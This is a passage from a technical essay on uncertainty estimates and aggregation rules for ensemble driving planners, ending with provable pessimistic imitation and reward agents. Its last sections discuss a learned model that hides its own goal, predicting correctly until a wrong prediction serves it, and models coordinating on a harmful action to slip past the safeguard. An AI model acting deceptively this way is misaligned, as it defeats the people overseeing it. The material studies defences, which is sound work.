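Neither shortcut applies directly to RIP, because its members are separate networks that share no g, and the density of a whole plan is generally not a bell curve even though the density of each step is. One could still estimate the mutual information by drawing plans from randomly chosen members, scoring each plan under the whole ensemble, and averaging log qₖ(y|x) − log q̄(y|x), where k is the member that produced the plan.

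### The variance of a plan's scores

Filos and colleagues use a simpler measure. For a single plan y, they compute

u(y) = Varₖ [ log q(y|x; θₖ) ]

This measure requires only the K scores the planner already computes. Like mutual information, it does not depend on the unit, because changing the unit shifts every member's score equally. But it describes one plan, whereas mutual information describes the scene by averaging over the plans to which the ensemble assigns high probability.

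The difference between mutual information and the variance of the members' log-densities matters most for improbable plans. If two members output N(0, 1) and N(0, 1.1²), their curves are nearly identical and their mutual information is only about 0.002 nats. But for a plan at y = 10, their log-densities are −50.9 and −42.3, a difference of about 8.6, and the variance is about 18. Both members give the plan an extremely low density and differ only in how low. A Gaussian's log-density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so a slight difference in width produces a large difference in log-density far out in the tail.

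When the members are close to each other, a simple approximation connects the two measures:

I ≈ ½ E[u(y)], averaging over plans y drawn from q̄

In this example u(y) averages about 0.0046, and the mutual information is half of that. At y = 10, u(y) is about 4,000 times the average. Plans that far out hardly affect the average because the ensemble almost never produces them.

A planner is meant to avoid such plans, but it can still choose one if every available plan is poor or if the goal term pulls the car somewhere no expert would go. The variance may then be high even in a scene well covered by the training data. Checking the scores helps identify this case, since all of them will be very low. Another option is to compute the variance for plans drawn from the ensemble as well as for the one the car is about to drive.

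The variance can also fail completely to detect ignorance. With members N(−3, 0.5²) and N(3, 0.5²), the mutual information is at its maximum, but at y = 0 both log-densities are −18.2, so the variance is zero. Without a goal term, y = 0 is also the plan with the highest ensemble minimum, so the car would steer between the two predicted positions and the variance would not flag its plan as uncertain.

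### Whether the split is well defined

Critics of the entropy decomposition accept its algebra but question whether its parts really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) still describes the decomposition as arguably the most common approach in machine learning, and says entropy has appealing theoretical properties and an intuitive interpretation.

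Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a yes-or-no outcome with an unknown probability θ of yes. Total uncertainty is at most 1 bit. A learner that considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally plausible seems to know nothing, yet its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner that is sure the answer is either always yes or always no, even though that learner knows more, having ruled out every θ in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

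This example depends partly on there being only two outcomes, because a single yes or no gives little information about whether θ is 0.4 or 0.6. With a continuous outcome, the order can reverse. If infinitely many members output bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5 and centres spread evenly from −3 to 3, the mutual information is about 1.2 nats, well above the 0.69 for two members centred at −3 and 3. With very wide bell curves, the two-member ensemble would again have the higher value. The objection is therefore weaker for driving models whose predictions are narrow compared with the differences between them. Members that favour different roads are also a problem for a planner, whether or not their conflict is called ignorance.

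Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding the parts together. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrives. If both have the same maximum, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric part of zero, even when the outcome is a coin flip. The members' average entropy is above zero at this stage only because the epistemic part starts out too low. This average estimates the true randomness using models that have not yet learned it, so it can be too high or too low.

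Their experiments show this for ensembles of ten image classifiers and for a Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve over the weights of one trained network and draws models from it. As they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of two image collections, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases, although the noise in the images had not changed. In another test, they gave random polygons to classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones. With the Laplace method, nearly all the added uncertainty was counted as epistemic, while with the ensemble both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose.

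Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, searched a much wider range of methods on ImageNet for pairs of estimators in which each responds to only one source of uncertainty. None of the existing approaches produced such a pair. They recommend choosing an estimator for a specific task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or deciding when to abstain. This seems right for a driving system too, because a score can work as an alarm without measuring only the model's ignorance.

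*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean too many different things. "Aleatoric", for instance, can refer to the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the members' average entropy, or the entropy that would remain after unlimited training, and these can all differ. The paper also rejects the common claim that aleatoric uncertainty stays the same on unfamiliar inputs while epistemic uncertainty rises, and the polygon test is a counterexample to that claim.

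They propose to begin with a decision and its loss. The uncertainty of a belief is the loss that someone who holds it expects even after choosing the best action by its lights. If the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, this gives the variance, and if the task is to state a density and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, it gives the entropy. The reducible part is then the amount by which the uncertainty would fall after training on unlimited further data:

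H(pₙ) − H(p_∞)

where pₙ is the prediction after n examples. The value depends on how the model learns and on which data it will receive, as in Young's example of the hidden bit. Mutual information is only an estimate of this reduction, and the estimate can be far off. Suppose all members output N(0, 0.5²) at a junction that nobody recorded, while real drivers turn left or right equally often. The mutual information is zero, but training on that junction would change the prediction completely. The entropy would even rise, so the "reducible" part was negative.

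Bickford Smith and colleagues criticise mutual information, but they also offer an explanation for its success in active learning. They argue that it approximates how much the next few observations will narrow down the model's parameters, so it can guide data collection without measuring all the uncertainty that data could ever remove. They still consider it suboptimal when the goal is better predictions. Berry and Meger's comparison of selection rules fits this explanation.

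Bickford Smith and colleagues treat a model's uncertainty and its accuracy against the outside world as separate objects. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) instead combines them in a single risk with three terms. A bias term captures the mismatch with the outside world, and variance and generalised entropy terms recover the usual uncertainties. The theory therefore includes the error that all ensemble members share, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate that error without knowing the truth.

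Some researchers use "epistemic" in a different sense. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, associate it with a low density p(x) of the input, so a classifier of cows and camels should have high epistemic uncertainty about a picture of a screwdriver. The entropy decomposition would give zero epistemic uncertainty if every ensemble member confidently answered "camel". They also argue against the common practice of refusing to answer whenever the epistemic score passes a threshold, because with a poor score the classifier will reject easy inputs and accept unfamiliar ones. Their method adds an "unknown" class to the classifier and learns how to weigh the epistemic score against the ordinary classes. They learn this weighting from familiar images only, relabelling the 5% with the highest epistemic scores as unknown.

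Whether uncertainty comes from the data or the model also matters more when the system or its engineers can do something about it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the distinction in general but concede that it may be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide immediately. It is more useful to a car that can hand control to a human, or to engineers who can record more data at roundabouts.

A proposal from June 2026 keeps the distinction but gives up entropy. Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, measure uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that contains a given share of the probability. They object that the entropy of a density can be negative and is sensitive to its far tails. Variance, the usual alternative, can exaggerate the uncertainty of a density with two peaks. The two ensembles from the beginning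 of this section illustrate the point:

| Members' output | Entropy of the average | Variance of the average | Length of the smallest 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| All N(0, 2²) | 2.11 | 4.00 | 7.8 m |
| N(−3, 0.5²) and N(3, 0.5²) | 1.42 | 9.25 | 3.9 m |

The second ensemble is more uncertain when measured by variance, because its peaks are far from their common mean, where almost no outcome falls. The 95% region consists of two short stretches and excludes the gap between them.

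Goring and colleagues apply this measure to the true distribution of outcomes for the aleatoric part and to the learner's distribution over model parameters for the epistemic part. The total is the aleatoric part multiplied by a penalty that grows as the model's prediction departs from the truth. It is not the sum of the two parts, because they have different units. They prove that both measures satisfy a revised version of Wimmer and colleagues' requirements. For example, epistemic uncertainty should not change when a belief moves without becoming wider.

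They tested the total measure with ensembles of ten networks on three artificial problems, checking whether the predictions it ranked as most certain had the lowest errors. A version that averages over all region sizes beat variance and entropy on all three problems, but only matched them in a test on active learning. The main results used the true density, which is not available outside such an experiment. The experiments did not test whether the measure separates ignorance from noise.

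A more basic problem for ensembles is that the theory assumes a continuous distribution over parameters. Five trained networks are five separate points, so the smallest region containing them has zero volume however much they disagree. Applying the theory would first require spreading the points into a continuous distribution, and the epistemic measure would then depend on how wide a spread was chosen.

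## The minimum and other ways to combine the members' scores

The minimum is one of six aggregates in common use for reducing the members' log-likelihoods Lₖ to a single number:

- The maximum, max Lₖ. Filos and colleagues call it the best-case model and tested it only as a baseline.
- The mixture, log [(1/K) Σₖ exp(Lₖ)], which averages the densities first and takes the logarithm afterwards.
- The mean log-likelihood, (1/K) Σₖ Lₖ, which takes the logarithms first and averages afterwards.
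- The mean minus the variance of the Lₖ. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used this to flag unfamiliar inputs, under the name WAIC score. The variance term penalises points whose likelihood depends heavily on which model one happens to use.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, the average of the worst fraction α of the scores. With α = 1 it is the mean, and with α = 1/K it is the lowest score.
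- The minimum, min Lₖ.

The table applies them to four invented plans under three members. CVaR here averages the two lowest scores (α = 2/3).

| | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | −2 | −25 | −8 | −3 | A |
| Member 2 | −30 | −3 | −9 | −3 | B or D |
| Member 3 | −28 | −27 | −10 | −18 | C |
| Maximum | −2 | −3 | −8 | −3 | A |
| Mixture | −3.1 | −4.1 | −8.7 | −3.4 | A |
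| Mean | −20 | −18.3 | −9 | −8 | D |
| Mean minus variance | −182.7 | −136.6 | −9.7 | −58 | C |
| CVaR | −29 | −26 | −9.5 | −10.5 | C |
| Minimum | −30 | −27 | −10 | −18 | C |

Plan A has one excellent score and two terrible ones, D has two good scores and a poor one, and C has three mediocre ones. How these plans would turn out depends on which member is right, and the scores alone don't determine which risk to take. Only B can clearly be ruled out, because D scores at least as high under every member.

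With CVaR, the choice switches from C to D once α exceeds 0.8. With the mean minus variance, it switches to D if the designer multiplies the variance by a weight below about 0.02.

The mean minus variance can also fall when a member's score rises, a defect that the other five lack. Suppose member 1's score for C were −2 instead of −8 and the other scores stayed the same. The mean would rise from −9 to −7, but the variance would rise from 0.7 to 12.7, so the aggregate would fall from −9.7 to −19.7. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, prefer CVaR for a related reason. CVaR is a coherent risk measure and variance is not. Coherent measures satisfy a standard set of axioms, one of which is that doubling every value doubles the measured risk. Doubling every value quadruples the variance.

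Four of the six rules belong to one family. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, study the power mean of the members' densities,

M_r = [ (1/K) Σₖ qₖʳ ]^(1/r)

where r works as an optimism parameter. The mixture has r = 1. As r approaches zero, M_r becomes the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the mean log-likelihood. As r goes to plus or minus infinity, M_r becomes the maximum or the minimum. When the members nearly agree, a series expansion gives

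log M_r ≈ mean + (r/2) · variance

so the mixture adds half the variance to the mean. It rewards disagreement, which is the opposite of what the WAIC score does. Setting r = −2 roughly reproduces the WAIC score for plan C (−9.5 against −9.7). For plan A, where the members are far apart, the two have little in common: the power mean is −29.5 and the WAIC score is −182.7. A power mean always stays between the lowest and the highest score, but nothing stops the mean minus variance from falling far below the lowest.

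### Averaging densities or averaging logarithms

The average of K positive numbers is never more than the largest of them and never less than the largest divided by K. For the mixture this means

max Lₖ − ln K ≤ log [(1/K) Σₖ exp(Lₖ)] ≤ max Lₖ

With three members, the mixture score is at most 1.1 below the maximum, and with ten members at most 2.3. Plan A's two low scores barely affect its mixture score, which would still be −3.1 if they fell from around −30 to −3,000. More generally, the mixture of K members will choose a plan if one member scores it more than ln K above every score that any member gives any other plan.

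Averaging the densities is sensible for a forecast. If each member has a one-third chance of being right, the averaged density is the correct density for what an expert will do. Member 1 gives A a high density, so an expert may well drive it. Averaging is a problem for a planner because the other two members' scores imply that an expert would practically never drive A, and the average is almost the same whether a member's score is −12 or −30, since both densities are close to zero.

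Filos and colleagues propose two aggregates, the minimum and one that they call model averaging. They describe model averaging as the use of the predictive posterior from Bayesian decision theory. But the predictive posterior averages densities,

∫ p(θ|D) q(y|x; θ) dθ

and its logarithm, for an ensemble with equal weights, is the mixture. Their formula averages the log-likelihoods instead, and their own summary of the operators labels it a geometric mean. Choi and colleagues keep the two quantities apart by the names that the statistician Sumio Watanabe gave to the corresponding losses: the mean of the logarithms belongs to the Gibbs loss, and the logarithm of the mean to the Bayes loss. For plan A the two differ by about 17, and for the table as a whole they lead to different choices. Someone who read the description and programmed a Bayesian mixture would get a much less cautious car than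 the one that Filos and colleagues tested.

The mean log-likelihood can still have a Bayesian justification if the log-likelihood itself is the utility, the measure of how good an outcome is, because the mean is then the expected utility over the posterior. Filos and colleagues similarly suggest treating each model as a separate task with log-likelihood as its utility, so that the mean gives a Pareto-efficient plan, one that no other plan can beat under one model without losing under another. This is true, but Pareto efficiency doesn't narrow the choice much. In the table, it excludes only B and leaves A, C and D.

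The goal likelihood log p(G|y) is the same for every member, so it adds the same amount to each of the six aggregates, but its effect on the choice depends on the aggregate. Filos and colleagues give the example of a bell curve around the goal position whose standard deviation is a tolerance ε. If D ends exactly at the goal and C ends four tolerances away, D gains 8 on C, which is just enough to cancel C's lead under the minimum. Under the mixture, D already leads C by 5.3, so the same goal term doesn't change the choice. A designer who changes the aggregate therefore has to adjust the goal tolerance again.

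### More members make the minimum more cautious

Suppose the members' scores for a plan are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected minimum is 0.85σ below μ with three members, 1.16σ with five, 1.54σ with ten and 2.5σ with a hundred. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) states that, for independent scores from any continuous distribution with finite variance, the expected minimum never rises as members are added. With K members, it is at most (K − 1)/√(2K − 1) standard deviations below the mean, or 1.33 for five members. For large normal ensembles, *Voronoi-Elitism Genetic Algorithm* (2026) derives an approximate distance of √(2 ln K) standard deviations. This approximation grows at the right rate but is inaccurate for small ensembles, giving 1.79 instead of 1.16 for five members.

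Planning by the minimum therefore resembles planning by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and K sets the multiple. Take one plan with a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4, and another with −12 and 1:

| Members | Expected minimum, first plan | Expected minimum, second plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −11.4 | −12.8 |
| 5 | −12.7 | −13.2 |
| 10 | −14.2 | −13.5 |

The first plan scores higher on average with three or five members, but the second scores higher with ten, even though the plans, data and training are the same. Adding members to improve the uncertainty estimate also makes the car drive more cautiously. Here σ excludes any error that the members share.

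The effect also makes it hard to say what the ensemble minimum approximates. Filos and colleagues define the worst case over all models with non-zero posterior probability, then evaluate it over the K trained ones. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the minimum over all possible models would be minus infinity for every plan, and the rule could not rank them. Limiting the ensemble to K members makes the rule usable, so K is part of the definition and not only a matter of computing power.

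Unlike the minimum, CVaR approaches a fixed value as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, the average of the worst 20% is 1.16σ below the mean with five members (where it is the single lowest score), 1.27σ below with ten, and 1.40σ below in the limit. A designer can set the degree of caution with α, then add members to estimate CVaR more accurately.

### One badly trained member

With the minimum, a low score from one member is enough to give a plan a low combined score. If training went wrong for a single member and it gives every plan a score of −40, all four plans in the table have a minimum of −40, and the choice between them depends only on the goal term. Filos and colleagues anticipate this case, which they call a "pessimistic but trivial model", and suggest CVaR as a softer alternative.

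A faulty member can also make the ensemble choose a bad plan, which is worse than cancelling the other members. Suppose a fourth member gives A, B, C and D the scores −40, −45, −55 and −50. Its score is the lowest for every plan, so the minimum depends on this member alone and selects A, which two of the three sound members rate as terrible. The mean minus variance also changes from C to A. The mean log-likelihood still selects D, but it is not safe in general because a log-likelihood has no lower limit. A score of −1,000 from one of four members lowers the mean by about 250. Razafindralambo and colleagues describe the geometric mean as pessimistic and even dictatorial because the aggregate is zero if one member's density is zero.

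Ignoring the lowest score prevents the faulty member from determining the choice. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) uses the k-th smallest value over a set of sampled models, so a larger k means less pessimism. With k = 2, the four-member ensemble chooses C again. CVaR over the lowest two scores, which is their average, also chooses C, but only by −32.5 to −34, because one of the two scores in each average comes from the faulty member.

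In the original ensemble of three, the second-lowest score favours D because this rule discards member 3's −18. If only member 3's training happened to prepare it for this kind of scene, the discarded score was the one useful warning. No way of combining the scores can determine whether the outlying member is broken or right. Engineers can test each member on familiar scenes held out of training and remove any that perform poorly. This catches failed training but not a member that goes wrong only in unfamiliar scenes.

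In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) used CVaR with some success on a real vehicle, a small off-road car trained by reinforcement learning. Their ensemble is somewhat different, in that each member predicts a distribution of returns, where a return is the total future reward after an action. They average these distributions and choose actions by the CVaR of the result. They do not use the worst case because it can be very noisy and, in a random environment, have no lower bound. Their car ended up more than 10% faster than with the comparison methods and had fewer than half as many failures during training. Part of this improvement may come from a second component, which restricted the car to gentle actions at first and gradually widened the limits.

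Stachowicz and Levine prove that the CVaR of the averaged distribution is never higher than the average of the members' CVaRs. If one member predicts a return of exactly 10 and another exactly 0, their CVaRs at α = ½ are 10 and 0, which average 5. The averaged distribution puts half its probability on each value, so its CVaR is 0, and the disagreement has made the rule more cautious. But two members that agree completely, each predicting 0 or 10 with equal probability, produce the same averaged distribution and therefore the same CVaR of 0.

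Eriksson and colleagues separate the two cases by applying one risk measure to the returns within each member and another across the members. If the inner measure is the mean and the outer one is CVaR at α = ½, the first pair scores 0 and the second scores 5, so the rule penalizes ignorance but not chance. In RIP, each member already gives a plan a single number, so only the outer measure is needed.

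### The worst case against the average

Filos and colleagues justify the minimum by Wald's rule, arguing that any model with non-zero posterior probability may be the true one. An advocate can add that the minimum avoids the need to choose a weight for each member, which averaging requires. Equal weights imply that every member is equally likely to be right about a scene that none of them has learned about, and nothing in the training supports this. Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members do not behave like samples from the posterior, which makes equal weights harder to defend.

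A Bayesian can reply that choosing which models to take the minimum over involves the same judgement in a cruder form, because each model is either counted in full or left out. The minimum also doesn't depend on how many members score a plan well. If 99 members gave D a score of −3 and one gave it −18, a planner using the minimum would still choose C.

One argument for averaging is that, if the weights and utilities are right, choosing by expected utility gives the best result on average by definition. There is also evidence that averages make better forecasts. Razafindralambo and colleagues combine the members' densities with a power mean of exponent r, rescaled so that it adds up to one. They prove that for r between 0 (the geometric mean) and 1 (the mixture), the log-likelihood of an outcome under the combined density is always at least the average of the members' log-likelihoods. Outside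 this range the guarantee fails. Their example for the minimum has two classifiers choosing between two answers, which give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The rescaled minimum gives it a probability of 0.091, with a log-likelihood of −2.40, slightly worse than the average of −2.36.

They also trained ensembles of ten networks to classify small photographs, film reviews and images of skin lesions. In all three tasks, the minimum assigned lower likelihood to the correct answers than single networks did on average. The best r was about 0.3 to 0.5 for the lesions, 0.6 to 1 for the reviews and 1.2 to 1.6 for the photographs.

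This is good evidence against the minimum as a forecasting rule, but only weak evidence against using it for planning. The tests used data of the same kind as the training data, while the minimum is meant for scenes unlike the training data. The rescaling makes a forecast better or worse, but it is the same for every plan in a scene, so it cannot change which plan has the highest score.

The better objection to averaging densities is that a density measures how expert-like a plan is, not how much harm it would do. Suppose a score below −15 means that the plan would end in a crash if the member giving that score is right. With equal weights on the members, the probability of a crash is 2/3 for A, 1/3 for D and zero for C. If a crash has a loss of 100 and C's hesitant driving has a loss of 1, the expected losses are 67 for A, 33 for D and 1 for C. A Bayesian planner with these losses therefore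 chooses C, the same plan as the minimum. If a crash had a loss of only 2, the planner would choose D, with an expected loss of 0.67 compared with 1 for C.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad each outcome would be, which neither the minimum nor the mixture takes into account. A Bayesian who specifies how bad a crash would be can be as cautious as anyone, and the caution then depends on the stakes instead of on K. The remaining question is whether the one-third can be trusted. If the true chance of a crash under D could be anywhere from 1% to 90%, a calculation based on 33% is unreliable, and it is reasonable to prefer the plan that no member scores badly. This seems the more realistic situation for a car in an unfamiliar street. It supports caution, though not the exact amount that an ensemble of three or ten happens to produce. In the driving tests by Filos and colleagues, the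 minimum and the mean log-likelihood both did better than a single model, and neither was better than the other in every test.

The right aggregate also depends on what the planner is for. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham et al., 2022), a survey of ways to combine densities, concludes that no rule is best for every application. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses two rules in one system. To collect experience in simulated robotics tasks, the system acts on the maximum across an ensemble of models that predict the results of actions, so it tries plans that look good under at least one model. This is acceptable in simulation, where a robot that falls over still produces useful data, but not in a real car, where a bad plan could cause a crash. When the system estimates how valuable a situation is, it uses the median,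 because one over-optimistic model would distort the maximum.

### When every plan scores badly

All six aggregates only compare plans with each other, so lowering every score in the table by 1,000 would not change which plan each one selects. The search always returns a plan, however low the scores are. Without C, the plan with the highest minimum is D at −18, and without C and D it is B at −27. The car will drive the returned plan unless a separate rule makes it stop.

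Filos and colleagues add such a rule in AdaRIP, an extended version of their method. If the variance u(y*) of the chosen plan's scores exceeds a threshold τ, the system prompts a human driver to take over and uses the driver's actions as new training data. They also mention falling back on a safe default behaviour. They set τ on separate validation data so that the share of missed warnings matches a preset level.

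The variance can be zero even when every member gives the chosen plan a very low score, so AdaRIP would sometimes continue when it should stop. A second threshold, on the ensemble minimum, would catch these cases, but it would need careful calibration. Sensible plans score lower in an empty car park than on a narrow lane, so a threshold strict enough for the lane could stop the car in every car park.

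## What can be proved about acting on the lowest probability

AdaRIP requests a driver's help when the variance of the scores exceeds a threshold chosen by an engineer. If the number of possible actions is finite, the ensemble members' probabilities can instead determine the rate of requests, which makes it possible to prove something about safety.

Suppose member k gives action a the probability pₖ(a), and the expert takes it with probability p*(a). If one member is exactly right, the minimum over members can't exceed the true probability of any action, because the right member is one of those in the minimum. This holds even if nobody knows which member it is. An imitator, meaning a system that tries to act as the expert would, can use this by taking each action with its minimum probability and asking the expert with whatever probability is left over:

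θ = 1 − Σₐ minₖ pₖ(a)

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Member 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The minima add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks the expert with probability 0.3. If member 1 is right, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the expert would. The expert's answers add to these probabilities, so action 3 happens with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with 0.10 if the expert acted alone. In general, an action becomes at most 1 + θ times as likely, and an action the expert would never take still never happens.

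With two members p and q, the rate of asking is a familiar quantity. Since min(p, q) = (p + q − |p − q|)/2, summing over the actions gives

θ = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

This is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of actions. For members 1 and 2 it is 0.2. With more members, θ is at least the largest distance between any two of them, and adding a member never lowers θ. Randomness alone does not make the imitator ask questions. If all the members give a left and a right turn equal probability, θ is zero and the imitator picks one at random. But θ is also zero when all the members are wrong in the same way, so the guarantee depends on having the right model in the set.

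### A much larger set of models

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) deals with this by starting from a huge, possibly infinite, set of models. The set could contain every computer program that outputs action probabilities within a certain time limit, with more prior weight on shorter programs. The imitator learns while it acts in a world that never resets, whereas earlier proofs about imitation covered only tasks that restart. The expert may act at random, and both the expert's behaviour and the world's response may depend on everything that has happened so far.

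Each answer from the expert changes the models' posterior weights by Bayes' rule. The imitator's own actions don't, because they carry no information about the expert. At every step the imitator ranks the models by weight and takes the minimum over a top set. The model in place n belongs to this set if

wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where α is a number that the designer chooses. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04 and α = 0.1, the first two models qualify. The third does not, because 0.06 is less than a tenth of 0.96. A smaller α lets in more models, up to 1/α of them, and makes the imitator more cautious.

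The results need three assumptions. The true model of the expert must be in the original set, with some prior weight w. The designer must choose α below w, ideally by a few orders of magnitude. For the result on dangerous events, the world and the expert must also react to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the expert took it.

### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the true model probably never leaves the top set. The reciprocal of its posterior weight starts at 1/w and does not rise on average. Such a quantity seldom grows to many times its starting value, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning one coin into a hundred. The true model is certain to be in the top set as long as the reciprocal is at most 1/α, so the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this chance is at most 1%.

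Next, the top models' predictions converge to the truth. Cohen and colleagues show that a weighted average of the n best models has an expected total squared error of at most 6/w + 3 over the learner's whole lifetime. The same bound holds for the average of the n − 1 best. The two averages differ only by model n, which has a weight of at least α in the first, so model n's expected total squared error is at most 4(6/w + 3)/α². The top set can hold at most 1/α models, so the sum of their expected errors is at most (24/w + 12)/α³.

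That calculation assumes that the learner observes the expert at every step, whereas the imitator observes the expert only when it asks, which has probability θ. This extra factor turns a bound on squares into a bound on cubes:

E [ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ s, where s = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

Here |A| is the number of actions. The sum can stay finite only if the rate of asking goes to zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if θ fell as 1/√t, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the expected number of questions would grow without limit.

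The last step concerns dangerous events. While the true model is in the top set, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the expert, so a whole course of events is at most (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)… times as likely. Ten steps with θ = 0.3 allow a factor of 14, and a thousand steps with θ = 0.001 allow a factor of 2.7. This doesn't immediately give a fixed factor for every bad event, because the event might occur mostly in the unusual runs where the imitator asks a great deal. Allowing for this, Cohen and colleagues prove that

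p · exp[ −(t² s / p)^(1/3) ] ≤ P(B)

where P(B) is the probability of the bad event B within t steps if the expert acts throughout, and p is its probability under the imitator in runs where the true model stays in the top set. The other runs add at most α/w. As P(B) goes to zero, p must go to zero too, though far more slowly.

The numerical values of these bounds are almost useless. With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 7 × 10¹⁵. An imitator making ten decisions a second could ask the expert every time for 23 million years without violating the bound on questions. The bound on dangerous events is uninformative, even for a single step, unless the expert's probability is below about e^(−193,000). However, the simple factor 1 + θ already shows that one step can at most double the probability. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it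 can be improved. They suggest letting the expert act alone for a while first, which would usually raise the true model's weight.

The imitator did much better than the bounds in the paper's one simulation, where it chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. A client would leave if the choices clearly departed from the expert's pattern. There were about half a million models, one of them correct, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. About 12,000 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the expert 487 times on average, and no client ever left. This is encouraging because it suggests that the bounds are loose, but the true model was in the set, which is the hardest assumption to satisfy in practice.

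### The same idea with rewards

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier applied a minimum to an agent that pursues a reward, and so may do better than an imitator, which can at best match its expert. The agent's models describe the world rather than the expert. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the posterior, and follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest. At some steps it lets a human mentor act instead, mainly when the mentor's policy appears likely to earn much more.

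Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent probably never causes an event E for the first time, even if its designers never thought of E. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No observation made before E can tell the two worlds apart, so the ratio c of their weights never changes. As long as the imaginary world is among the models considered, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, and the agent will do something else or hand over to the mentor. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

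(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior weight of the real world. With w = 0.01, c = 0.001 and β = 0.9999999, this is 1%.

The argument requires that the set of models contain both the real world and the imaginary one, that a program can recognise E within the computing limits placed on the models, and that real rewards never fall to zero. The argument also applies to harmless and useful novelties, so the agent is conservative in general. The mentor could still cause E. Cohen and Hutter show that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero but give no rate.

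This agent need not behave like its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, where heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. However large β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. That is sensible if the reward is right, but it means the result protects only against unprecedented events, while the imitation result also limits events that are merely rare.

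### Criticisms and replies

Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presents the imitation result as an answer to the danger that a learned model might have a goal of its own and predict the expert correctly until a wrong prediction would serve that goal. If the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns it, such a model cannot make any action more likely while the true model is also in the set, and can only cause the imitator to ask the expert a question.

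In the comments, Koen Holtman described what happens if α is too large. Suppose 10 billion models have equal weight and have all predicted correctly so far. With α = 0.0001, the top set holds 10,000 of them and probably excludes the true one. If all the other models then switch to the same harmful action, the imitator takes it without asking. An α below one in 10 billion would keep every model in the top set.

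Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to the number of questions. His example, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, has N models and N decisions, and at each decision one model disagrees with all the others. At one of these decisions, the model that disagrees is the true one, and the action the others favour is catastrophic. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision this is, so to be safe it has to ask all N times. The number of questions can therefore grow as 1/w, which is enormous if the true model is one of countless programs. Cohen accepted this and noted that his own bound is even worse, but he found the example unrealistic because he expected most wrong models to contradict the expert early and drop out quickly.

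Vanessa Kosoy proposed asking less often. When there are two possible actions and each model makes a definite prediction, her rule is to take the action predicted by the models with more total weight, if their lead exceeds ε. Here ε is the most weight that dangerous models could have in total. The number of questions is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, where δ is the least weight the true model could have. Christiano agreed with the count but thought ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

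The objection that matters most for ensembles is that their members may make the same mistakes. Evan Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to make highly correlated errors, increasingly so as they get larger. Vlad Mikulik pointed out that the method offers no protection if all the top models err together. Cohen agreed that the errors of an ensemble of neural networks may be correlated, and replied that he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

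### Later versions

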